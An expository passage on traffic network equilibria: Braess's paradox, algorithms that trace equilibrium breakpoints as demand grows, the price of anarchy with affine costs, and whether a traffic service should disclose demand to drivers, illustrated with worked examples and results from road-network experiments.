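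As demand grows, an edge can lose traffic, but no vertex becomes quicker to reach from $s$ if all slopes are positive. Under a unit current, the potential at any vertex other than $s$ and $t$ is the average of its neighbours' potentials, weighted by $1/a_e$. All potentials therefore lie between those of $s$ and $t$, which are 0 and $R$. So between breakpoints, the travel time from $s$ to any vertex changes at a rate between 0 and $R$.

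The area under the curve for $\lambda$ between demands 0 and 6 is 386, which is the minimum Beckmann potential we found earlier for demand 6. Cominetti and colleagues prove in general that the minimum potential is a convex function of demand whose derivative is $\lambda$.

### Following the equilibrium from zero

Klimm and Warode turn this picture into an algorithm that finds the breakpoints in order. It builds on a method by Katzenelson for circuits whose resistors have piecewise linear characteristics. If all slopes are positive, it works as follows:

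1. Start at $d = 0$ with every edge empty. The potential at each vertex is the free-flow time from $s$, and the edges on the cheapest routes are active.
2. Solve $\hat L\,\hat\varphi = (0, \dots, 0, 1)^{\top}$, with the 1 in the row of $t$. The solution gives the rate at which each potential rises with demand. The flow on an active edge $e = (v,w)$ changes at the rate $(\varphi_w - \varphi_v)/a_e$.
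3. For each active edge that is losing traffic, calculate how far demand can rise before the edge is empty. For each inactive edge whose potential difference is growing, calculate how far demand can rise before the difference reaches $b_e$. The smallest of these increases leads to the next breakpoint. If there are none, the current formulas hold for all higher demands.
4. Remove the edge that has become empty or add the one that has become active, and return to step 2.

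In Braess's network, the free-flow times to $u$, $w$ and $t$ are 0, 10 and 10, and the active edges initially form the middle path $s \to u \to w \to t$. The potentials of $u$, $w$ and $t$ rise by 10, 11 and 21 per unit of demand. The edge $u \to t$ costs 50 when empty, and the potential difference between its ends starts at 10 and grows at rate $21 - 10 = 11$, so the edge becomes active at $d = 40/11$. The edge $s \to w$ becomes active at the same demand. With all five edges active, the potentials rise at rates $20/13$, $11/13$ and $31/13$. The edge $u \to w$ now carries $40/11$ units, and its flow falls by $9/13$ per unit of demand, so it is empty after a further increase of $520/99$, at $d = 80/9$. Without it, the rates are 5, 0.5 and 5.5. The potential difference along $u \to w$ keeps falling, so that edge stays inactive. No other edge can change its status, so the algorithm stops.

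We don't need to solve the system in step 2 from scratch each time, because an ordinary breakpoint changes only one edge. Let $\gamma$ be this edge's column of $\hat\Gamma$, and let $\kappa = 1/a_e$ if we add the edge and $-1/a_e$ if we remove it. The reduced Laplacian then changes by $\kappa\gamma\gamma^{\top}$, a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

$$\left(\hat L + \kappa\,\gamma\gamma^{\top}\right)^{-1} = \hat L^{-1} - \frac{\kappa}{1 + \kappa r}\,\hat L^{-1}\gamma\gamma^{\top}\hat L^{-1}, \qquad r = \gamma^{\top}\hat L^{-1}\gamma .$$

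Here $r$ is the effective resistance between the ends of the edge before the change. With $n$ vertices, this update takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for ordinary elimination. Klimm and Warode bound the total time for $K$ breakpoints by $O(n^{2.4} + n^2K)$ if no ties occur, where the first term is the time to compute the initial inverse.

Two useful facts follow from the formula. The rate $\varphi_w - \varphi_v$ along the edge is divided by $1 + \kappa r$, which is positive, so it keeps its sign. An edge that has just become active therefore gains traffic, and one that has just become empty doesn't immediately return. The slope of $\lambda$ changes to

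$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \frac{\kappa\,(\varphi_w - \varphi_v)^2}{1 + \kappa r},$$

so it falls when an edge joins and rises when an edge leaves. For $u \to w$ at $d = 80/9$, we have $\kappa = -1$ and $r = 11/13$, and the slope rises from $31/13$ to 5.5.

Verbree and Cherukuri prove that such a rise always indicates Braess's paradox. If a single edge leaves, it is empty at the breakpoint, so $\lambda$ is the same there with and without it. Removing the edge makes the slope of $\lambda$ steeper, so $\lambda$ is smaller without the edge at slightly lower demands. At those demands, closing the edge would make every driver faster. A planner who already has the curve can check for such a rise with little computation, whereas detecting the paradox in general is NP-hard.

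### Ties, one-way roads and constant edges

Two edges can change status at the same demand, as $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ do at $40/11$ because the network is symmetric. If the offset of $s \to w$ were 50.1, there would be two breakpoints, at about 3.636 and 3.646.

Other ties persist when we change the numbers slightly. Suppose the shortcut consists of two edges, $u \to z$ and $z \to w$. The same traffic uses both, so they become empty at the same demand. If we removed both, $z$ would have no active edge and the reduced Laplacian would be singular. We should remove only $z \to w$, because $u \to z$ is still the minimum-cost route to $z$.

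The 2018 version of Klimm and Warode's algorithm resolves ties with a rule like those used in the simplex method. It shifts the potentials by infinitesimal amounts of different orders, so that the edges change status one after another. But this may take exponentially many steps at a single tie. The alternative is to ask how one more unit of traffic would spread over the active edges. The answer is the flow $z$ of one unit from $s$ to $t$ that minimises

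$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{e \in A} a_e z_e^2 ,$$

where $z_e$ may be negative on edges that carry traffic but not on empty ones. This is a convex quadratic program, which takes polynomial time. The journal version, *Parametric Computation of Minimum-Cost Flows with Piecewise Quadratic Costs* by Klimm and Warode (2022), uses one rank-one update for each ordinary step and one such program for each tie. The start can be a tie as well. If all offsets are zero, for example, every edge is active and empty at zero demand.

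One-way roads create a further difficulty because when one drops out, the remaining active edges might no longer connect all the vertices. This doesn't arise in Katzenelson's circuits, where current can flow through a resistor in either direction, so no edge ever drops out. Klimm and Warode show that, without ties, the active edges can fail to connect all the vertices only if they fail to connect $s$ to $t$. This doesn't happen with affine costs. If a single active edge connects the part of the network around $s$ to the part around $t$, it carries the entire demand, so its flow rises with demand and it stays active. The problem does occur if costs jump or roads have capacity limits. All the potentials on the side of $t$ must then rise together, while the flows stay the same, until an edge between the two sides can take more traffic. The algorithm raises these potentials in a single step.

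We cannot calculate the flows on constant edges from the potentials, so the algorithm has to track them separately. The rank-one formula also fails when a constant edge becomes empty and drops out. While the edge is active, the potential difference between its ends is fixed, and the inverse no longer contains the information we need to remove this constraint. Klimm and Warode therefore also store and update the inverse for a network in which the edge has a positive slope, such as 1. In the worst case, this requires one additional matrix for every constant edge.

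For nonlinear costs, *Approximate Parametric Computation of Minimum-Cost Flows with Convex Costs* (2022) replaces each cost function with a piecewise linear one and then applies the exact algorithm. The software package paminco, described in *Parametric Minimum Cost Flows*, also includes this method.

### Networks with exponentially many breakpoints

The number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with the size of the network. To show this, Klimm and Warode start with the textbook version of Braess's network and replace the zero-cost edge $u \to w$ with a copy of the entire network in which the constant edge costs are a tenth as large. They then replace the copy's zero-cost edge in the same way, and so on.

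The construction works because traffic on the shortcut first rises and then falls back to zero. As total demand grows, the inner copy receives more traffic until all of its sets of used edges have occurred. Then the outer roads come into use, traffic leaves the inner copy, and the same sets occur in reverse order. The outer roads are empty in the first pass but not in the second, so the sets for the whole network are all different. Each additional layer doubles their number. With $j$ layers, the network has $2j+2$ vertices and $4j+1$ edges, but $2^{j+1}$ different sets of used edges, including the empty set at zero demand. For example, a network with ten layers has 41 edges and 2,048 sets.

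No algorithm can list so many pieces in polynomial time. Finding the equilibrium at a single demand is still easy, because it is a convex quadratic program. The construction needs free-flow times that differ by a factor of $10^{j-1}$, which no road network has for large $j$.

### Series-parallel networks

In a series-parallel network, traffic on an edge never needs to fall as total demand rises. If two parts of the network lie end to end, both carry the whole demand. If they lie side by side, the traffic in each depends only on their common cost $\lambda$, which never falls as demand rises. In both cases the demand on each part rises or stays the same, and the same argument applies within each part, down to single edges.

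When some edges have constant costs, there may be several equilibria for the same demand, and we have to choose one. For example, if two parallel roads each cost 1 regardless of traffic, any split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium. As demand rises, we could choose equilibria in which all the traffic switches from one road to the other, but we can instead keep the existing traffic where it is and add only the new traffic.

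The slope $R$ of $\lambda$ also never rises in such networks, so $\lambda$ is concave. Effective resistances add when we join networks end to end. When we join them side by side, the reciprocals of the resistances add, counting only the parts in use. Since no part loses traffic as demand grows, more demand can only bring more parts into use, which never raises $R$. If all edge costs have positive slope, edges join the active set but never leave it. The active set contains at least $n-1$ edges at the start, so there are at most $m-n+1$ breakpoints, compared with the exponential number in nested Braess networks.

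### How far a small increase moves the traffic

Cominetti and colleagues report a result by Englert and colleagues (2010) that if demand rises by $\varepsilon$, the flow on each edge of any network changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The path flows can change much more. In some networks, a tiny increase in demand moves all the traffic to previously unused paths, which overlap so much with the old ones that the flow on each edge hardly changes.

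For affine costs with positive slopes, the bound for edges follows from the unit current. Current runs only from lower to higher $\varphi$, so it can't run in a cycle. It therefore consists of currents along paths from $s$ to $t$ that add up to 1, and no edge can carry more than 1 in either direction. The flow on an edge thus changes by at most one unit per unit of demand between breakpoints, and it doesn't jump at them. In Braess's network, the flow on $u \to w$ reaches this bound in light traffic, when it grows by one unit per unit of demand.

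Englert and colleagues also bounded the equilibrium cost. For affine costs, raising demand by a given percentage raises $\lambda$ by at most the same percentage. To see why, note that the unit current has the lowest energy $\sum_e a_e z_e^2$ of all unit flows on the active edges, and that this energy is $R$. The equilibrium flow divided by $d$ is also a unit flow, so

$$R\,d^2 \le \sum_e a_e x_e^2 \le \sum_e (a_e x_e + b_e)\,x_e = \lambda d .$$

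Hence $Rd \le \lambda$, so $h = \lambda - Rd$ is never negative, and $\lambda = Rd + h$ grows at most in proportion to demand. The increase is often much smaller. In Braess's network, raising demand by 10%, from 6 to 6.6, raises $\lambda$ by only 1.6%.

### When drivers don't know the demand

The same curve describes drivers who know only the probabilities of different demands. As we saw earlier, they divide themselves between routes as if the demand were certain to be $\tilde d = \mathbb E[d^2]/\mathbb E[d]$, which Griesbach and colleagues call the virtual demand. If $\lambda = Rd + h$ on the piece of the curve that contains $\tilde d$, the expected total travel cost is

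$$\mathbb E[d]\;\lambda(\tilde d) = R\,\mathbb E[d^2] + h\,\mathbb E[d] .$$

Both expectations are linear in the probabilities, so the expected cost is piecewise linear in drivers' beliefs. Griesbach and colleagues prove this for any number of possible demands. They also state that the equilibrium flow is piecewise linear, but the share of drivers on an edge is in general a ratio of two linear functions and becomes linear only when we multiply it by $\mathbb E[d^2]$.

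Griesbach and colleagues ask what a traffic service that knows each day's demand should tell drivers. The service announces in advance how it will choose its messages, possibly at random, and sends every driver the same message. Drivers then update their beliefs about the demand and settle into the corresponding equilibrium. The service could disclose the demand every day, say nothing, or reveal it only partially.

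Suppose the demand is $d_k$ with probability $\mu_k$. Under full disclosure, the expected total cost is $\sum_k \mu_k d_k \lambda(d_k)$. Let $q_k = \mu_k d_k / \mathbb E[d]$ be the share of all trips that take place on days with demand $d_k$. The virtual demand is the average of the $d_k$ with these weights, and

$$\text{cost of silence} - \text{cost of disclosure} = \mathbb E[d]\Big(\lambda(\tilde d) - \sum_k q_k\,\lambda(d_k)\Big).$$

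If $\lambda$ is concave, this is never negative, so disclosure is at least as good as silence. The same comparison applies to the drivers' updated beliefs after any vaguer message. Full disclosure is therefore always best on series-parallel networks. Griesbach and colleagues prove this by induction on how the network is built.

In Braess's network, whether disclosing the demand to drivers lowers the average total cost depends on the possible demands. If the demand is 2 or 6 with equal probability, disclosure lowers the average from about 358 to 328. But if it is 6 or 12 with equal probability, disclosure raises the average from 945 to 972. The virtual demand is then 10, so drivers who don't know the demand avoid the middle path. When the demand is 6, they split 3–3 between the other two paths, at a cost of 83 per driver. Drivers who know that the demand is 6 also use the middle path, and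 the cost per driver is 92.

The best policy can also be partial disclosure. Griesbach and colleagues give an example similar to the textbook version of Braess's network, in which the two long roads always cost $1/2$, the shortcut costs $1/20$, and the demand is 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The expected cost is 0.670 with full disclosure and 0.665 with silence. It falls to 0.655 if the service warns of heavy traffic on every busy day and on a randomly chosen half of the quiet days. After a warning, the virtual demand is 0.9, which is just high enough that no one uses the shortcut.

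They use this example to prove that full disclosure is best for all costs and demands only on series-parallel networks. Every other network contains an edge that routes from $s$ to $t$ can cross in either direction, if we ignore one-way restrictions. They reduce the network to their example by giving some of the edges around it zero cost and others a cost too high for anyone to use them.

### What happens on real road networks

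To find out how often this matters, Griesbach and colleagues tested six road networks, none of them series-parallel. For each network, they drew 40 random pairs of origin and destination and assumed that the demand was equally likely to be high or a fifth as high. They computed the active sets for all beliefs about these two demands, which are also the active sets for all demands between them. The last column gives the cost of silence relative to the best policy:

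| Network | Edges | Active sets (average) | Active sets (maximum) | Pairs with full disclosure best | Extra cost of silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 4.67 | 9 | 100% | 0.64% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 5.15 | 12 | 100% | 0.52% |
| Berlin-Friedrichshain | 523 | 5.28 | 12 | 98% | 0.49% |
| Berlin-Prenzlauer Berg | 749 | 4.90 | 11 | 100% | 0.42% |
| Berlin-Tiergarten | 766 | 5.10 | 11 | 100% | 0.51% |
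| Berlin-Mitte | 871 | 5.15 | 11 | 100% | 0.45% |

In the experiment, the number of active sets hardly grows with the size of the network and is never close to exponential. Having so few active sets also makes the best policy easy to compute, because a linear program can find the policy from a list of them. But the experiment does not cover demands below a fifth of the high demand, where there may be further breakpoints. It also sends all of the network's traffic between a single pair of points. The flows came from a conjugate Frank–Wolfe method with an accuracy of $10^{-4}$, which may be too coarse to detect edges with very little traffic.

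In each network, the expected cost was not a concave function of the drivers' beliefs for 9% to 22% of the pairs, so the argument for series-parallel networks did not apply to them. At even odds, full disclosure was still the best policy for nearly all of these pairs, and for the rest its expected cost was on average less than 0.01% higher than that of the best policy.

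## What the system says about inefficiency

Wardrop's second criterion is met when the average journey time is as low as possible, which for a fixed demand means the lowest total travel cost. The flow that achieves this solves the same kind of linear system as the equilibrium, with every slope doubled. If we know the equilibrium at every demand, we therefore also know the best possible flow at every demand and how far the equilibrium is from it.

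### The flow with the lowest total cost

The total cost of a flow $y$ is $\sum_e (a_e y_e^2 + b_e y_e)$. This is also the Beckmann potential of a network in which edge $e$ costs $2a_e x + b_e$. The optimal flow is therefore an equilibrium of that network, and on its active edges it satisfies

$$\pi_v + 2a_e y_e + b_e = \pi_w .$$

The extra term $a_e y_e$ is the delay that one more unit of traffic causes to the $y_e$ units already on the edge. Drivers ignore this delay when they choose a route, but a planner has to count it.

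If we write $x = 2y$, the equation becomes $\pi_v + a_e x_e + b_e = \pi_w$, which is the original edge equation. The inequalities for inactive edges don't change, and $x$ brings $2d$ units to the destination. So $x$ is an equilibrium for twice the demand, and

$$\text{optimal flow at demand } d \;=\; \tfrac12 \times \text{equilibrium flow at demand } 2d .$$

Cominetti and colleagues credit this scaling law to Roughgarden and Tardos. In Braess's network, the equilibrium at demand 12 has 6 units on each outer path, so the optimum at demand 6 is the 3–3 split, with a total cost of 498. The equilibrium at demand 6 has a total cost of 552, about 1.11 times as much. The optimum at demand 3 has 1 unit on each of the three paths, so a planner would also use the middle path when traffic is light.

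Write $C^*(d)$ for the lowest total cost at demand $d$. Substituting the scaling law into the total cost shows that $C^*(d)$ is half the minimum Beckmann potential at demand $2d$. The derivative of the minimum potential is the equilibrium cost, so

$$\frac{dC^*}{dd} = \lambda(2d).$$

At demand 6, the lowest total cost rises at a rate of $\lambda(12) = 116$ per unit of added traffic. Of this, 83 is the cost of the added trips and 33 is the delay they cause other drivers. Tolls of 30 on $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ and 3 on $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ would charge drivers for that delay. The outer paths would then cost 116 and the middle path 130, so the 3–3 split would become an equilibrium.

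The factor of 2 is specific to affine costs. Cominetti and colleagues mention a similar law that O'Hare and colleagues found in 2016 for a family of nonlinear costs. If every edge costs $a_e x^p + b_e$ with the same power $p$, the calculation above works with the factor $(p+1)^{1/p}$ in place of 2. For $p = 4$, a common choice in traffic models, the factor is about 1.5.

### Why the loss is at most a third

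The ratio of the equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost is the price of anarchy. For affine costs, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is never more than $4/3$, however large the network is. The variational inequality gives a short proof. Let $x$ be an equilibrium, $y$ any other flow with the same demand, and $C$ the total cost. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
C(x) = \sum_e c_e(x_e)\,x_e &\le \sum_e c_e(x_e)\,y_e = C(y) + \sum_e a_e (x_e - y_e)\,y_e \\
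&\le C(y) + \tfrac14 \sum_e a_e x_e^2 \\
&\le C(y) + \tfrac14\, C(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $(x_e - y_e)\,y_e$ is largest when $y_e = x_e/2$. Rearranging gives $C(x) \le \tfrac43 C(y)$, and we can take $y$ to be the optimum.

The modern version of Pigou's two-road example shows that no smaller bound is possible. One road costs $x$, the other always costs 1, and the demand is 1. At equilibrium everyone takes the first road, at a total cost of 1. At the optimum half of the traffic takes each road, for a total cost of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. Drivers who move to the constant road lose nothing, and those who stay on the first road save half of their travel time.

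The last step of the proof discards the offsets. If we stop one line earlier, we get a bound that depends on the share $\sigma$ of the equilibrium's total cost that comes from congestion:

$$\frac{C(x)}{C^*(d)} \le \frac{1}{1 - \sigma/4}.$$

In Pigou's example, all the cost comes from congestion, so $\sigma = 1$. In Braess's network at demand 6, congestion accounts for 332 of the total cost of 552, and the bound is 1.18. A planner can calculate this bound from the equilibrium without knowing the optimum.

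We can also express the loss in terms of extra traffic. Since $C^*$ is convex with derivative $\lambda(2d) \ge \lambda(d)$,

$$C^*\!\left(\tfrac54 d\right) \;\ge\; C^*(d) + \tfrac{d}{4}\,\lambda(d) \;\ge\; \tfrac34\, d\lambda(d) + \tfrac14\, d\lambda(d) = d\lambda(d).$$

Selfish routing never has a higher total cost than optimal routing of 25% more traffic. In Pigou's example, the equilibrium at demand 1 and the optimum at demand 1.25 both have a total cost of 1.

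### How the ratio changes with demand

The bound of $4/3$ says little about a particular network at a particular demand. For Braess's network, we can calculate the ratio at every demand from the formulas for $\lambda$ and the scaling law:

| Demand | Total cost at equilibrium | Lowest total cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to $20/11$ | $21d^2 + 10d$ | $21d^2 + 10d$ | 1 |
| $20/11$ to $40/11$ | $21d^2 + 10d$ | $(31d^2 + 1010d - 800)/13$ | rises to 1.24 |
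| $40/11$ to $40/9$ | $(31d^2 + 1010d)/13$ | $(31d^2 + 1010d - 800)/13$ | falls to 1.19 |
| $40/9$ to $80/9$ | $(31d^2 + 1010d)/13$ | $5.5d^2 + 50d$ | falls to 1 |
| $80/9$ and above | $5.5d^2 + 50d$ | $5.5d^2 + 50d$ | 1 |

The optimal flow changes its active set at demands $20/11$ and $40/9$, half the demands at which the equilibrium does. Between $20/11$ and $40/11$, a planner would send some traffic along the outer paths, while selfish drivers all take the middle one. The ratio is highest at $d = 40/11$, the demand above which drivers start using the outer paths.

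Cominetti and colleagues prove that for affine costs the ratio always reaches its maximum at a breakpoint of the equilibrium. To see why, suppose that $\lambda = Rd + h$ near demand $d$ and $\lambda = R'd + h'$ near demand $2d$. Integrating $dC^*/dd = \lambda(2d)$ gives

$$\frac{d\lambda(d)}{C^*(d)} = \frac{Rd^2 + hd}{R'd^2 + h'd - g}$$

for some constant $g$. This constant is never negative, because it is a quarter of the difference between $\sum_e a_e x_e^2$ at demand $2d$ and the lowest value this sum could have if flows on the active edges could be negative. The derivative of the ratio has the same sign as

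$$(Rh' - hR')\,d^2 - 2Rg\,d - hg .$$

The last two terms are never positive, so this expression can change sign at most once as $d$ grows, and only from negative to positive. Between two breakpoints of the equilibrium, the ratio can therefore only fall, rise, or fall and then rise. The breakpoints of the optimum don't affect this, because $C^*$ has a continuous derivative, so the ratio has no kinks there.

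The same formulas explain why selfish routing does little harm at very low and very high demand. When $d$ is at most half the first breakpoint, the equilibria at $d$ and $2d$ use the same piece of the curve and $g = 0$, so the ratio is exactly 1. Above the last breakpoint, the two again use the same piece, and their total costs differ only by the constant $g$, which becomes negligible as the costs grow. In between, the ratio can rise and fall several times, as Cominetti and colleagues show for a two-layer nested Braess network with constant costs of 1 on the inner roads and 10 on the outer ones. The ratio is 1 up to a demand of $1/2$, rises and falls back to 1, remains at 1 between demands 2 and 3, and then rises to a higher peak before it returns to 1 and stays there.

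We saw that the slope of $\lambda$ falls at a breakpoint where an edge becomes active and rises at one where an edge drops out. The slope of the ratio jumps in the same direction. In Braess's network, the ratio's slope drops from about $0.18$ to $-0.09$ at $d = 40/11$, where two edges become active, and rises from $-0.03$ to 0 at $d = 80/9$, where $u \to w$ drops out. O'Hare and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations and conjectured that it holds generally. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, proved it for smooth, strictly increasing costs and any number of origins and destinations, as long as all demands grow in proportion. They also found counterexamples in which the demands grow in other ways.

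In real cities, selfish routing seems to add much less than a third to the minimum total travel time. Cominetti and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Boston, London and New York by Youn and colleagues, in which the ratio of equilibrium to minimum total travel time was close to 1 in light and heavy traffic and stayed far below the worst case in between. The ratio had sharp peaks and smooth low points, as the theorem for affine costs predicts.

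### Many origins and destinations

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues extended these results to networks with many origins and destinations. The demand is then a list of numbers, one for each origin-destination pair, and the active set changes along surfaces in the space of possible demands. For affine costs, these surfaces consist of finitely many flat pieces, which divide the space into cells. The scaling law still holds if we double all the demands. Within each cell, the ratio reaches its maximum on the boundary, which generalises the result about breakpoints.

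A network of three places illustrates this. The roads $A \to B$ and $B \to C$ each cost $x$ when $x$ units use them, and a direct road $A \to C$ costs $x + 90$. Suppose 30 units travel from $A$ to $B$, 30 from $B$ to $C$, and 15 from $A$ to $C$. At equilibrium, the 15 units go through $B$ at a cost of 90 each, because the direct road would also cost 90. The total cost is 4,050. If they took the direct road instead, their cost would rise to 105 each, but the other 60 units would each save 15, and the total would fall to 3,375. The ratio of the two totals is 1.2, the highest in its cell.

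Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard benchmark with 24 nodes, 76 one-way links and 528 pairs of origins and destinations. With affine costs, they scaled up all demands together and found 247 demand levels at which the optimal flow changes its active set. The equilibrium changes its active set at exactly twice each of these levels. Since the scaling law is a theorem, this mainly confirms that their computation is accurate. The sizes of the losses are more informative. In the one cell for which they plot the ratio in detail, it peaks at 1.003, so selfish routing there wastes at most 0.3%.

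Nonlinear costs add a further complication. When only the demand between nodes 10 and 16 varied, the ratio had two kinks close together, but that traffic used the same direct link throughout. The kinks came from traffic between two other pairs of nodes, one of which stopped using a path while the other started using a new one. So a planner who sees such a kink can't assume that the growing traffic has changed its routes.

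### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, a planner has to persuade some drivers to take a road that is slower for them, but in Braess's paradox, closing a road is enough to make everyone faster. *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza and Gorla, 2026) illustrates this with the textbook network. At demand 1, every driver needs 2 units of time with the free edge $u \to w$ and $3/2$ without it, so the ratio is again $4/3$. With affine costs, adding a road can never raise the equilibrium cost by a larger factor, because the old equilibrium flow is still possible in the new network and the new optimum therefore costs at most as much as the old equilibrium.

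The linear system shows when an added road does harm. Suppose we add $u \to w$ to a network, it attracts $z$ units of traffic, and the other active edges stay the same. For those edges, the effect is the same as if $z$ units left the network at $u$ and came back in at $w$. The right-hand side of the system for the potentials therefore changes by $+z$ in the row of $u$ and $-z$ in the row of $w$. Since $\hat L^{-1}$ is symmetric, its row for $t$ contains the potentials $\varphi_v$ that a unit current from $s$ to $t$ creates in the old network. The equilibrium cost therefore changes by

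$$\lambda_{\text{with}} - \lambda_{\text{without}} = (\varphi_u - \varphi_w)\,z .$$

The road is harmful if $\varphi_u > \varphi_w$, that is, if an electric current through it would run from $w$ to $u$, against the traffic. In Braess's network, $\varphi_u = 5$ and $\varphi_w = 0.5$, so each unit of traffic on the road adds 4.5 to everyone's cost. At demand 6 the road carries 2 units, which raises everyone's cost by 9, from 83 to 92.

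Drivers travel against the current because the road lets them avoid the two offsets of 50, and they use it at all demands below $80/9$. In light traffic, the road lowers everyone's cost. The middle path costs $21d + 10$ when everyone takes it, compared with $5.5d + 50$ on the outer paths without the road, and the two are equal at $d = 80/31 \approx 2.58$. Between that demand and $80/9$, the road raises everyone's cost. The increase is greatest at $d = 40/11$, where the cost rises by 23%, from 70 to about 86.4.

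Verbree and Cherukuri prove that any set of paths that causes the paradox at some demand must lower the equilibrium cost at some smaller demand, as this road does. This follows from the Beckmann potential, whose minimum at demand $d$ is the area under the curve of $\lambda$ from 0 to $d$. A new road cannot raise this minimum, since the old flows are still possible, so if the new curve is above the old one at some demand, it must be below it at some smaller demand. In Braess's network, the area between the curves is about 51.6 on each side of $80/31$, so the benefit and the harm cancel exactly by the demand at which the road becomes empty. But the harm occurs at higher demands, when more drivers are travelling, so the road increases the average total cost if every demand from 0 to $80/9$ is equally likely.

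Even when the road does harm, closing it isn't always the best solution. At demand 3, the total cost at equilibrium is 219 with the road and 199.5 without it. The road is still useful at this demand, but too many drivers take it. The optimum sends one unit along each of the three paths and costs 193. A toll on $u \to w$ worth 20 units of time would bring this about, since all three paths would then cost 71, including the toll.

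### When an added road cannot do harm

Lu and Miller prove that Braess's paradox cannot happen if all offsets are zero. Without offsets, the total cost is $\sum_e a_e x_e^2$, which is twice the Beckmann potential. The equilibrium minimizes the potential, so it also minimizes the total cost and is therefore the optimum. After we add a road, the old equilibrium flow is still available, so neither the minimum potential nor the total cost at equilibrium can rise.

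This agrees with the rule that adding a resistor never raises the effective resistance of a circuit. Without offsets, reaching $w$ costs $(\varphi_w - \varphi_u)\,d$ more than reaching $u$ before we add the road. Drivers use the road only if this difference is positive, so they travel in the same direction as the current, and by the formula above, $\lambda$ falls. With offsets, drivers may travel against the current, so $\lambda$ can rise even though the effective resistance falls.

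A new road directly from $s$ to $t$ is also harmless, whatever the offsets. Lu and Miller point out that any traffic it attracts leaves less on the old network, and less traffic never raises the equilibrium cost.

More generally, the shape of the network can rule out the paradox for all costs and demands. Fiorenza and Gorla summarise earlier work showing that, once we delete every edge that lies on no simple path from $s$ to $t$, the paradox is impossible exactly if the remaining network is series-parallel. An existing algorithm checks this in time proportional to $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of edges. Fiorenza and Gorla show how to repeat the check after each added road in time proportional to $m$ on average. The check is much easier than the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the paradox occurs for given costs and a given demand, but it is less informative because most real road networks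 aren't series-parallel.

### How common harmful roads are in street grids

In September 2026, Lu and Miller counted how many possible new roads could cause the paradox in rectangular street grids. All streets lead towards the corner opposite the origin and have the same cost $ax + b$. Every route therefore has the same number of blocks and the same total offset, so the offsets don't affect how traffic divides. The equilibrium is a pure electrical flow in which every street carries some traffic.

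Now add a road from $u$ to $v$ that brings drivers $k$ blocks closer to the destination and costs $b'$ when empty. Drivers use it if

$$kb - (\varphi_u - \varphi_v)\,d > b' .$$

The first term is the offset they save, and the second is the extra congestion they face. As in Braess's network, the road raises everyone's cost by $(\varphi_u - \varphi_v)\,z$ if it carries $z$ units and all streets stay in use. If some streets become empty, the increase is at most this large. This explains why the paradox requires the two conditions stated earlier, $\varphi_u > \varphi_v$ and $k > 0$, since nobody would use the road if $k$ were not positive. When both hold, we can produce the paradox by making the new road free and choosing $b$ just large enough to attract a little traffic. Such a road does no harm at high demand, because the condition for using it fails and it stays empty.

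Along every street, $\varphi$ rises in the direction of travel, so a new road that goes forward along both axes of the grid has $\varphi_v > \varphi_u$ and cannot cause the paradox. Only a road that goes forward along one axis and backward along the other can cause it, and few of those do. Square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks have no such road. Among grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks, the 52 by 100 grid has the highest share of possible new roads that can cause the paradox, about 4.1%. The share is generally highest in grids about twice as long as they are wide, and is only 1.5% for the 100 by 100 grid.

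These shares include every road that is harmful for at least one choice of costs, so the share at any given costs and demand is the same or lower. Verbree and Cherukuri cite a result that a large random network almost certainly contains some set of edges that causes the paradox at some demand. The shares are consistent with that result, because a network with thousands of possible sets can easily contain a harmful one even if a typical road is not harmful.

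Lu and Miller also improve the bound of $4/3$ for grids. If the grid has $m$ by $n$ blocks and $m \ge n$, a new road multiplies the equilibrium cost by at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{\rho + 2\sqrt{\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{m+n}{m-1} .$$

For a square of 10 by 10 blocks, this is about 1.19. It approaches 1.207 for large squares and $4/3$ for long, thin grids. Nobody knows whether any grid comes close to these limits, but Lu and Miller proved that if there is a worst possible road, it must be free at every level of traffic.
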